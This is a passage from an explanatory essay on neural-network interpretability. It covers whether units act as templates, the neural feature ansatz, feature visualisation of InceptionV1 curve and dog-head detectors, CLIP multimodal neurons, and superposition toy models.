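He imagines a network that recognises bananas and has 128 units in its last hidden layer. The output unit's 128 weights define a "bananaward" direction, and its threshold defines a hyperplane with the banana pictures on the far side. None of the 128 hidden units is a banana unit, though some may well respond to bananas of a particular ripeness, which the output unit then ignores. He compares the process to kneading dough in reverse. Each layer turns the dough and presses it flat, and over many layers this separates ingredients that began mixed together. The pressing is necessary because a hundred turns without it would be equivalent to a single turn.

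The unit u is a minimal example of the mechanism. Without the ReLUs, h₁ + h₂ becomes (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is zero for every input. With them, each lower unit outputs zero when the other pixel is brighter, so the sum responds to contrast in either direction. Agüera y Arcas is right that this is how invariance is built, but ReLU removes only the differences between inputs below the threshold and fully preserves those above it. He therefore calls the invariance limited and the yes-or-no answer approximate.

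The same mechanism will also merge unrelated features. If h₁ detected bicycles and h₂ detected lettuce, u would respond to both, with the same weights and threshold. A sceptic would call that unit polysemantic, whereas the unit that responds to contrast looks like a successful abstraction. The two units compute the same function of their inputs and differ only in what those inputs detect.

### Templates as memories

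Agüera y Arcas also points out that once a network has learned to recognise fruit, a new output unit for apples can use the last hidden layer's activity for a single picture of an apple as its weights. The unit's template is then a stored memory of that picture, and the unit will respond to other apples too.

Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist who worked on radial-basis networks in the 1980s and 1990s, makes a related comparison for whole networks. In *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines* (2021) he likens deep networks to the associative memories of the 1960s, which stored pairs of patterns and produced the second when given the first. He thinks today's networks are in effect approximate look-up tables, as radial-basis networks are, and that this should temper expectations of them. On this view stored examples and their neighbourhoods matter a great deal, but as properties of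 the whole network's behaviour, which can resemble a table of remembered cases even if no single unit holds one.

Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield, in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), studied when individual units hold a template. In their model, each stored pattern's influence grows as the nth power of its overlap with the network's current state. Suppose two patterns have overlaps of 10 and 8. With n = 2, their influences are 100 and 64, so both matter. With n = 20, the first pattern's influence is about 87 times the second's, so the best match almost entirely determines the outcome.

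When Krotov and Hopfield trained such networks on handwritten digits, the learned patterns changed from feature-like to prototypes as they raised the power n. At low powers, each pattern captured a part or aspect of a digit that many digits could share, and the network combined many of these patterns. At high powers, the patterns looked like complete digits. They also showed that each version corresponds to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, and that n = 2 corresponds to ReLU, so standard units are at the feature end of the range. A unit that stood for a whole concept by itself, as Wilczek seems to have in mind, would be closer to the prototype end. A high power alone does not turn a half-space into a neighbourhood, but in their associative memory every state is a list of +1s and −1s, so all states have the same length and overlap does measure distance.

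### Whether training makes weights resemble the activity they receive

The weights of u, which match a pattern that never occurs, did not come from training. If training tended to align a unit's weights with the activity that reaches it, such cases might be rare, and "template" would be a better word for the weights.

There is a simple reason to expect some resemblance. Each step of ordinary gradient training changes a unit's incoming weights by a multiple of the activity pattern that the unit has just received. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so the random starting values gradually fade. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, work out where this leads. Once training has converged, the condition they start from implies that a unit's weights are

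w = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ δᵢ h(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is the activity that reaches the unit for training example i, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The number δᵢ is the rate at which the error on that example would rise if the unit's weighted sum rose. The weights are therefore a sum of patterns that the unit has actually received. But the sum adds examples for which a higher activation would help and subtracts those for which it would hurt. The result could be a contrast between dogs and wolves that looks like neither. It could also be a mixture, in the way that (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

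Most of the theory describes a whole layer through the matrix WᵀW, where W holds the layer's incoming weights. Each diagonal entry is the total squared weight that the layer's units give to one input, and the other entries record which inputs they weight together. One proposal, the neural feature ansatz (an "ansatz" is an educated guess about the form of an answer), is that after training WᵀW is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product. This second matrix is computed by taking the rates at which the network's output changes with each input to the layer, multiplying them together in pairs, and averaging over the data. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that its diagonal entry for an input is large if small changes in that input tend to change the output a lot. If the ansatz holds, the weights reflect how much the inputs affect the output, which may differ from how active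 they are.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the ansatz in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) and found first-layer correlations above 0.97 between the two matrices on a variety of classification tasks. They also used it to let a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, learn which features matter. In a later comparison by Boix-Adsera and colleagues on 120 tabular datasets, this raised average accuracy from 83.7 to 85.1 per cent. A kernel machine has no hidden units, so at least some of what people call feature learning can happen without units to carry the templates.

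The small network that computes u satisfies the ansatz exactly in its first layer. Its gradient is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the outer product of each vector with itself is the same matrix. The ansatz therefore implies little about templates, since it does not distinguish a template from its opposite.

Several groups have tried to explain why the ansatz works as well as it does:

- Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, traced the correlation to the way that gradient steps make the weights line up with a layer's sensitivity to its own weighted sums, and analysed the early part of training mathematically.
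- Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for networks of L layers with no ReLU or other nonlinearity, given suitable starting weights, and found that the power must be 1/L. They also constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as one likes and still violate it.
- Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a formula for WᵀW that must hold at convergence if there is weight decay, and argued that the ansatz usually succeeds because it resembles this formula.

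Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which the ansatz and the new formula make very different predictions. The correct output is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but nearly all the training examples are the single input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so the ansatz predicts large weights on those. The trained network instead put most of its weight on x₃ and x₄, because their product has fifty times the effect in the rare examples where it is not zero. The similarity between the ansatz's prediction and the real matrix was below 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.994 for the new formula. This dataset was deliberately contrived; on digits and small photographs, both did reasonably well and the new formula generally did better. But the new formula fits poorly for most of training and becomes accurate only near the end, so it describes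 the finished weights much better than it explains how they develop.

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, by Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues including Poggio (2024), proposes the canonical representation hypothesis, the theory that most directly addresses resemblance between weights and activity. It predicts that after training, the corresponding matrices for a layer's activity, its weights, and the gradients that measure how the error depends on that activity will all be proportional to one another. This applies both to the activity entering the weights and to the weighted sums leaving them, giving six relations. One is that weights are large in exactly the directions where the incoming activity is large. The unit u would violate this relation because its weights combine two inputs that are never active together.

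Ziyin and colleagues propose that the matrices line up because randomness in the training steps, which spreads the activity out, comes into balance with weight decay, which shrinks it. The proof assumes that activity and gradients have roughly constant lengths, and that the network has both reached a minimum and stopped fluctuating on average. They acknowledge that the last two conditions conflict, since training on small random batches never quite stops moving the weights.

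Their experiments partly support the hypothesis. In the last layers of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations passed 0.7 quite early in training and kept rising. Alignment was generally better in later layers and with stronger weight decay. In a network trained on unlabelled photographs, activity and gradients were well aligned in the fully connected layers but less so in the convolutional ones. The researchers limit the hypothesis to fully connected layers, which excludes most of the layers where people have looked for recognisable feature detectors.

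Perfect alignment would also support the template account only in part. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if all six relations hold exactly, the activity is equally strong in every direction it occupies, and the weights only rotate it. Directions irrelevant to the task would have disappeared, which resembles abstraction, but none of the remaining directions would stand out as the one a unit should match.

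As of 2026 the matter is not settled. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which is on the whole an optimistic survey, call the neural feature ansatz "heuristic and inexact", though often strikingly accurate about the most important directions. They count the work of Ziyin's and Boix-Adsera's groups as partial explanations. (Boix-Adsera is also one of the survey's authors.)

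Even a complete theory of WᵀW would not determine each unit's template. For example, a layer whose two units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same WᵀW as a layer whose units have weights of about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each unit in the first layer responds to one input, while in the second layer one unit responds to the sum of the inputs and the other to their difference. The matrix determines which directions the layer as a whole is sensitive to, but not how the layer divides those directions among its units.

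## The case from feature visualisation that units detect recognisable features

The mathematics does not determine what individual units match, so researchers have had to find out by experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one stimulus after another, but someone studying an artificial network can calculate how to change a picture so that a chosen unit responds more strongly, and repeat this until the unit's activation is far higher than usual. This technique is called feature visualisation, or activation maximisation. The pictures it produces are a major reason many researchers believe that units in trained networks detect things people recognise, such as curves, wheels and dogs' heads.

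### Climbing towards a picture

The procedure starts with an image x of random noise. The researcher computes the gradient of the unit's activation, ∇a(x). This has one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the activation rises as that value rises. The next image is

x + η∇a(x)

where η sets the size of the step. The researcher then computes a new gradient for the new image, and so on for hundreds or thousands of steps.

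In a ReLU network, this gradient is the unit's row of A[x], its input template for the current image. Each step therefore adds a faint copy of that template to the image, and the unit may have a different template for the changed image.

For a unit in the first hidden layer, the template stays the same. With the four-pixel edge detector, whose weights are −1, −1, 1, 1, every step darkens the two pixels on the left and brightens the two on the right, until the strip is half black and half white and matches the template. If the unit is off at the start, ReLU makes the gradient zero and the picture doesn't change. Maximising the weighted sum before ReLU avoids this.

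The contrast unit u computes the absolute difference in brightness between two pixels, so the result depends on the starting point. At (0.5, 0.4) the gradient is (1, −1), so a step of 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.3), and the climb ends at (1, 0). A climb from (0.4, 0.5) ends at (0, 1). Both pictures excite u as much as possible, but each shows only one of the two directions of contrast that u detects.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list several things a researcher can maximise, including a unit's activation at a single position in the image and the activation of a whole channel, which they used for most of their pictures. For an output class such as "dog", they preferred to maximise the raw score rather than the final probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

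Searching for natural examples is simpler than optimising an image, but it cannot separate what activates a unit from whatever usually accompanies it. Olah illustrates this in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, with a unit in InceptionV1. This network, also called GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that Google trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The unit's natural examples are dogs' heads, but they would look much the same if it detected only snouts, or a kind of fur found on heads. The optimised image contains eyes, a snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the unit detects the whole head.

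### Why the unrestrained result looks like noise

Without further precautions, the climb produces a fine-grained, meaningless pattern that excites the unit strongly. Part of the reason is that many tiny changes add up. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and has a gradient of about 0.01 in size. Changing every number by 0.01 in the helpful direction is barely visible, yet it raises the activation by about 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Drawing a visible object requires coordinated changes to many pixels, whereas the climb can adjust each pixel separately. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

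The network's design also adds a checkerboard pattern to the picture. To save computation, some layers apply their filters only at every second position. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls under two filter positions and the rest fall under one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every other pixel, which produces the checkerboard. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call this an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully understand the patterns.

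### What each restraint does

Most of the progress in feature visualisation has come from better ways of suppressing this noise. The most direct ways are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image slightly after each step. Both discourage all fine detail, including the sharp edges of real objects, so some researchers use a filter that smooths an area without blurring its edges.

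Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each optimisation step. A pattern that excites the unit only when exactly aligned with the network's grid of filters stops working after a shift of a few pixels, so it builds up little over many steps. A dog's ear still looks like an ear after a small shift or rotation, so it remains in the image.

A Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and each step adjusts the strength of the waves rather than the brightness of the pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in ordinary photographs, so the method scales the waves to make a typical step change broad shapes more than fine detail. It also separates the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs. This changes which direction is steepest, and hence which of many peaks the climb is likely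 to reach, but not which images excite the unit most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the method merely speeds up the climb or also acts as a restraint.

For most of their pictures, they combined it with random transformations over 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

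A learned image prior is a much stronger restraint. The researcher first trains another network to generate realistic photographs from a short list of numbers, then adjusts that list instead of the pixels. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but if one contains a dog on a lawn, the lawn may come from the generator rather than from anything the unit detects. Strong restraints generally bring back the misleading correlations of natural examples, while weak ones let in patterns that never occur in photographs. Later experiments have directly tested how far the resulting pictures can be trusted.

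The diversity term has a different purpose. It makes several images at once and rewards them for differing, so that they may show different things that excite the same unit. For each image a, the researchers compute a table Gₐ by taking every pair of channels in a layer, multiplying their activations at each position and adding up the products. The table records which channels are active together but not where. They then maximise the unit's activation plus

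−Σ (Gₐ·G_b) / (|Gₐ| |G_b|)

where the sum covers all pairs of different images. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two tables, as in the previous section's formula for w·x, so the term is highest when the images contain different combinations of features.

Adding a diversity term changed the interpretation of several InceptionV1 units. One unit had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because its single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a furry texture. The natural images that activated the unit fitted this pattern, and they included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. A unit in a later layer responded to several kinds of ball. Another responded to cats, foxes and cars, which are hard to describe as one concept. The diversity term can also introduce irrelevant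 details, such as stray eyes.

These techniques were developed on ordinary photographs and may not work as well on other kinds of images. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, tried them on networks that classify medical images and concluded that simple activation maximisation was not enough to give visual insight into those networks. Accuracy could rise while the visualisations became harder to interpret.

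### From the cat neuron to GoogLeNet

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert credit the basic idea of optimising an image to activate a unit to Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2009), who used very little regularisation. It became famous through work by Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford (2012). They trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then searched it for units that responded to particular things. One unit responded to human faces and another to cats' faces, and the images optimised for them looked like a blurry face and a blurry cat. Because the frames had no labels, this seemed to be strong evidence that single units can come to represent concepts without being taught them. However, the "cat neuron" was not a very good detector. It separated cats from other pictures with about 75 per cent accuracy, on a test where always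 answering "no" would have scored about 65 per cent.

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013) took the photographs that activated a unit most strongly and ran the network's steps approximately in reverse to show which parts of each photograph were responsible. Their pictures progressed from corners and simple textures to dogs' faces and whole objects. Two years later, Google's DeepDream started from a photograph or from noise and strengthened whatever a whole layer already responded to. Its pictures, full of eyes and dogs' faces, made optimised images widely known, but they did not show what any one unit did.

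The 2017 article did this for every channel of GoogLeNet. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement of that work, describes the network detecting edges, then combining edges into textures, textures into patterns, and patterns into parts of objects. The pictures for the last layers showed more or less complete objects. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, call a very similar idea the original narrative of deep learning. In that narrative, which is almost exactly Wilczek's account, each unit builds a more abstract feature out of features in the preceding layer.

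But a series of suggestive pictures is not evidence that each feature is built from the one before. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged that the 2017 work had not shown how the units it visualised affected what the network did.

### The claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave the strongest general statement of the case. They were then at OpenAI and had spent thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

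- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In" compares these claims to Theodor Schwann's early version of cell theory, which made three claims, two of which survived and one of which was badly wrong. It argues that a strong view is worth stating clearly even if part of it turns out to be false.

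Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, so their claim that features are fundamental does not imply that every unit has its own concept. A single unit is one kind of direction, and they often found it the most useful kind to study, but they accept that some units respond to several unrelated things. Their claim is therefore weaker than Wilczek's. It would still hold if many units had no single template, provided that other directions in the layer were intelligible.

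Some researchers thought it almost trivial that networks contain meaningful units. Others suspected that image classifiers relied mainly on texture and that units which seemed to detect objects had been misunderstood. Olah and colleagues remark that people often lacked the words to distinguish a detector of objects from a detector of some texture that usually accompanies them. The group responded to the disagreement by picking a few units and collecting as many kinds of evidence about them as they could.

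### Evidence for curve detectors

The best-studied units are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, in its own range of orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose to study them in *Curve Detectors* (2020) because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed networks detect, and because a computer can easily draw curves.

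Optimised images for these units always contain curves, even when the optimisation objective includes a diversity term. The photographs that activate the units most also contain curves in the expected orientation. However, many of the top photographs for one unit, 3b:379, were of clocks, so someone looking only at photographs might have taken it for a clock detector.

Nick Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 3b:379. His categories were curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and curves in the right orientation produced the highest values. But the unit fires for about 11 per cent of the image patches in the dataset. Most of those activations are weak, and the images that produce them often have no obvious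 curve.

How much this matters depends on whether each case is weighted by the size of its activation. A hundred activations of 1 add up to the same total as a single activation of 100. When Cammarata and Goh's group applied this weighting, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires in noisy images. To support this, they visualised which units in the preceding layer had excited 3b:379, and often found a faint curve that the labeller had missed. This is reasonable evidence, though perhaps not fully independent, because the method weights each earlier unit by its connection to the curve detector and so is most likely to bring out curves.

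Drawings gave the researchers more control. Some simple drawn curves raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Brightness and colour made little difference, and the unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It responded partially to straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius, and to angles whose sides lay along the preferred curve. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded off the angles. However, some barely visible changes to a curve shifted the response by several standard deviations, so the unit is less reliable than its pictures suggest.

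The ten units also form a family that covers nearly all orientations, and other units that respond to two orientations help to fill the gaps. If a researcher rotates a photograph that excites one of the ten, that unit's response fades and a neighbour's rises.

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. The preceding layers contain simpler detectors for lines and for small curves. Each curve detector in mixed3b has a grid of weights, five by five, for every such unit. For an early curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve across the grid, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later unit's weighted sum is therefore large when short pieces of curve lie end to end along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Many of the simpler curve detectors respond weakly to curves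 facing the wrong way, and those in mixed3b do not, which is what one would expect if the negative weights cancel this response. For a curve detector with another orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated. (The published grids combine two steps of the calculation and leave out one ReLU between them.)

Units in the next layer that take input from the curve detectors mostly respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers tried to write a replacement for the curve detectors. Olah describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, building up to curves from simpler features, without copying the trained weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the artificial units responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the trained ones, across a range of radii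 and orientations. If the researchers had only imagined that the weights were organised to detect curves, a version based on their explanation would probably not have worked.

This curve detector is the best evidence for Wilczek's account in any large network. The template in the preceding layer is visible in the weights and corresponds to a pattern people recognise in the picture. One drawing of a curve conveys most of what the unit detects. Even so, the unit's response is graded, rather than occurring "precisely when" a match falls within some tolerance, and it does not respond to differences in colour and size that would change almost every pixel.

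It is less clear how typical these units are. Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Similar curve detectors turned up in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but Olah and colleagues described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve features, which were missing from the known family because researchers could not see them by looking only at single units.

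### Dog heads and cars

InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs, which is unsurprising because ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads through four layers. One set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image set to heads facing right. The two sets have negative weights on each other's features, which sharpens the difference between them. Later units have positive weights on both sets, so they respond to a head facing either way, which the researchers call "unioning over cases".

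A unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. The network could have recognised heads more crudely, by detecting eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the same region, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced something so orderly. They note that parts of a head also influence the later units by more direct routes. In his talk, Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, which suggests that the circuit affects the output.

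The final head detector works much like u. The pattern that best matches its weights combines left-facing and right-facing evidence, but the earlier units suppress one another, so the full pattern should rarely occur at any one place. The unit is easy to describe as a detector of dogs' heads in any pose, although no photograph could show a single head facing both ways. Olah and colleagues remark that its optimised image has impossible geometry. This is evidence for an invariant detector that no single picture captures, and it counts against Wilczek's unstated assumption that all the patterns matching a template look alike.

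A car detector in a middle layer, mixed4c, is closer to a template. It has positive weights on window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and on wheel detectors in the lower part. Wheels and windows can vary a great deal, but earlier layers handle much of that variation, so the template is much more definite in the preceding layer than in the pixels. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly seem to detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. This was one of the observations that led Olah and colleagues to the idea of superposition.

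### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and words

In 2005, neuroscientists reported that some cells in the human brain respond to the same person in very different forms. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. The paper covers only the half of CLIP that processes images, so a unit that responds to a word is responding to a picture of the word.

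The best-known example is a CLIP unit for Spider-Man, which responds to photographs of someone in the costume, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders and the written word "spider". By comparison, a face detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. Other CLIP units respond to emotions, regions of the world, holidays, art styles or brands.

The researchers classified a random sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model and judged 76 per cent to be interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88). Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things that were each intelligible, and 6 per cent made no sense to them. These figures are people's judgements, based on the images and words that activated each unit most, and do not measure how consistently the units respond.

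Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a unit associated with Donald Trump by different amounts. Among images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent were related to him. The unit also responded, more weakly, to colleagues such as Mike Pence and to political symbols such as campaign hats. Goh and colleagues therefore compare such units to topics rather than labels for individuals. On this view, the unit responds most strongly to Trump and less to things less closely associated with him. Most people whom CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own, and the network represents them by combinations of units.

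Some concepts seem to have no unit. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, says that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspected that some direction or more complicated pattern carried the information.

No picture of Spider-Man looks much like the word "spider", so a pixel template for this unit would have to be a list of very different pictures. Goh and colleagues needed a modified form of feature visualisation that can produce separate images of a unit's response to faces, text, logos or scenes. There is quite good evidence that the unit is intelligible, but almost none that it matches a template in the input. It may still match a template in the preceding layer, but that template would be a combination of features that are already abstract.

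Units that respond to both words and pictures can lead CLIP to misclassify images. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence. In a similar example from OpenAI, a unit for finance responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can lead CLIP to classify it as a piggy bank. The activation of such a unit does not by itself distinguish a written word from the thing it names.

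### Text patterns in language models

The same approach is harder to apply to language models because text consists of separate tokens. A researcher can make a pixel slightly brighter, but nothing halfway between "dog" and "cat" is recognisable as a word. Most work on language models therefore relies on examples of naturally occurring text.

Geva and colleagues, who described the incoming weights of a feed-forward unit as a key, studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They chose ten units at random from each layer, 160 in all, and found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated each unit most strongly. They then asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern that appeared in at least three of the 25.

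The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, between about 65 and 80 per cent of the sentence openings fitted at least one of the patterns. The patterns could overlap, so a typical unit does not necessarily detect three or four unrelated things. One unit, for example, responded to text that combined a topic, the military, with an ending, "base" or "bases". Three examples out of 25 is a low threshold, however, and people are good at finding patterns. The figures also cover only the strongest activations. They are good evidence that units respond most strongly to recognisable features, but much weaker evidence that each unit responds to a single concept.

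Most patterns in the lower layers were shallow, such as a sentence opening that ended with the word "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as text about television programmes. Geva and colleagues checked this difference by deleting words. In the lower layers, deleting the last word reduced the activation much more than deleting the first. In the upper layers, deleting the last word had less effect, as one would expect if the units were responding to the whole passage. The input template for the "substitutes" unit is easy to write down, but the closest equivalent for the television unit is a list of passages that may have no words in common.

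## The view that features are directions shared by many units

Several of the units described so far don't fit the idea that each unit represents one concept. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and the network spreads information about cars over units that mostly seem to detect dogs. CLIP can recognise San Francisco, but its makers could not find a San Francisco unit. The rival view is that such cases are normal because a network's features are directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's units, and a single unit is just one direction among many.

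Suppose a layer has two units with activations a and b, and pictures of dogs raise 0.6a + 0.8b. A unit in the next layer can compute this sum by weighting the first unit by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. This is no harder than giving a separate dog unit a weight of 1 and the other unit a weight of 0, so a separate dog unit would give the next layer no advantage.

### Patterns spread over many units

In a 1986 chapter, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart defined a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. The alternative is a local representation, which uses one unit per thing. They acknowledged that distributed representations are less familiar and harder to think about than local ones.

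*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) divides what the term covers into two arrangements, composition and superposition. The family-tree network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained is an example of composition, because its hidden units represented Colin by a combination of properties such as nationality and generation. Wilczek could accept that, because each hidden unit still has an intelligible template and only the representation of each person is spread across units. Superposition is a much bigger problem for him, because the layer stores more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap and a typical unit has no single meaning.

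"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples, was an early challenge to the idea that single units carry the meaning in modern image classifiers. It examined the natural images that scored highest along random directions in a late hidden layer. These images seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. The paper concluded that the meaning lay mostly in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

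This result shows that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a unit is special. People are good at finding something that a handful of pictures share, and photographs fall into natural clusters, so the top images for almost any direction may come from one cluster. But the result doesn't show that units are no better than random directions. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Neither result rules out that some well-chosen directions are better than both single units and random directions.

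### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit in a late layer of an image classifier whose optimised image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. For such units, optimisation often produced the same hybrid from different starting points, so the mixture was probably not an accident of a single run. Researchers call these units polysemantic.

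They seem to be especially common in language models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 units in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the failures may have been GPT-4's fault, but it is hard to believe they all were.

A network can still distinguish features that share a polysemantic unit. Suppose bicycles activate units 1 and 2, while lettuce activates units 1 and 3. Unit 1 is ambiguous on its own, but the next layer can distinguish bicycles from lettuce by using pairs of units. A researcher who examines one unit at a time would miss this.

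### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition offers an explanation of why a network would store features this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks with artificial data. Each feature is a number that is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h, and then recover them:

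h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ that represents feature i in h. To recover the feature, the network sums the entries of h, weighted by the entries of Wᵢ, then adds a bias and applies ReLU.

Without the ReLU, such a network does best by giving perpendicular directions to the most important features, as many as there are numbers in h, and ignoring the others. Storing an extra feature would help with that feature, but its direction would overlap with the existing ones, so each feature would produce false readings of others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. In the linear network, interference always cancels or outweighs the benefit of storing the extra feature.

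ReLU changes the balance. Suppose h has two numbers and there are five features, whose directions are arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is on, at full strength, the five weighted sums are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

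ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so they cause no error. A bias of −0.31 would remove the small positive ones too, but it would lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks instead have a slight negative bias and slightly longer arrows to compensate.

The scheme can fail badly when two features are on at once. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2. Without a bias, the network's output is then 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two features that are present. No decoder could fix this, because feature 2 on its own at a strength of 0.62 gives the same h.

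Superposition therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely on. If each of the five is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in about 2 per cent of cases. If each is on half the time, this happens in 81 per cent of cases. As expected, the trained networks stored only two of the five features when all were always on. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was off 90 per cent of the time, they stored all five, as a pentagon.

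A layer of n units has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. Real text and photographs also seem to suit superposition, since many features are rare. Most positions in a picture don't contain a dog's head, and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extended the toy model to 1,000 features. The arrows mostly had lengths near 0 or 1, so the network either stored a feature or largely ignored it, and it tended to represent frequent features better. Changing the weight decay changed the amount of superposition, which therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on its data.

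The pentagon network gives little evidence about units, because it applies no ReLU to h. Rotating all five arrows by the same angle would leave its output unchanged, so nothing makes an arrow line up with one of the two numbers in h. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network, with ten features and five hidden units that each apply a ReLU.

| How often each feature is on | Best arrangement found |
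|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | Each unit has one feature |
| 20–50% | Three features have their own units, and three more share two units |
| 5–8% | Eight features share five units, all polysemantic |
| At most 4% | Each of the ten features has a pair of units |

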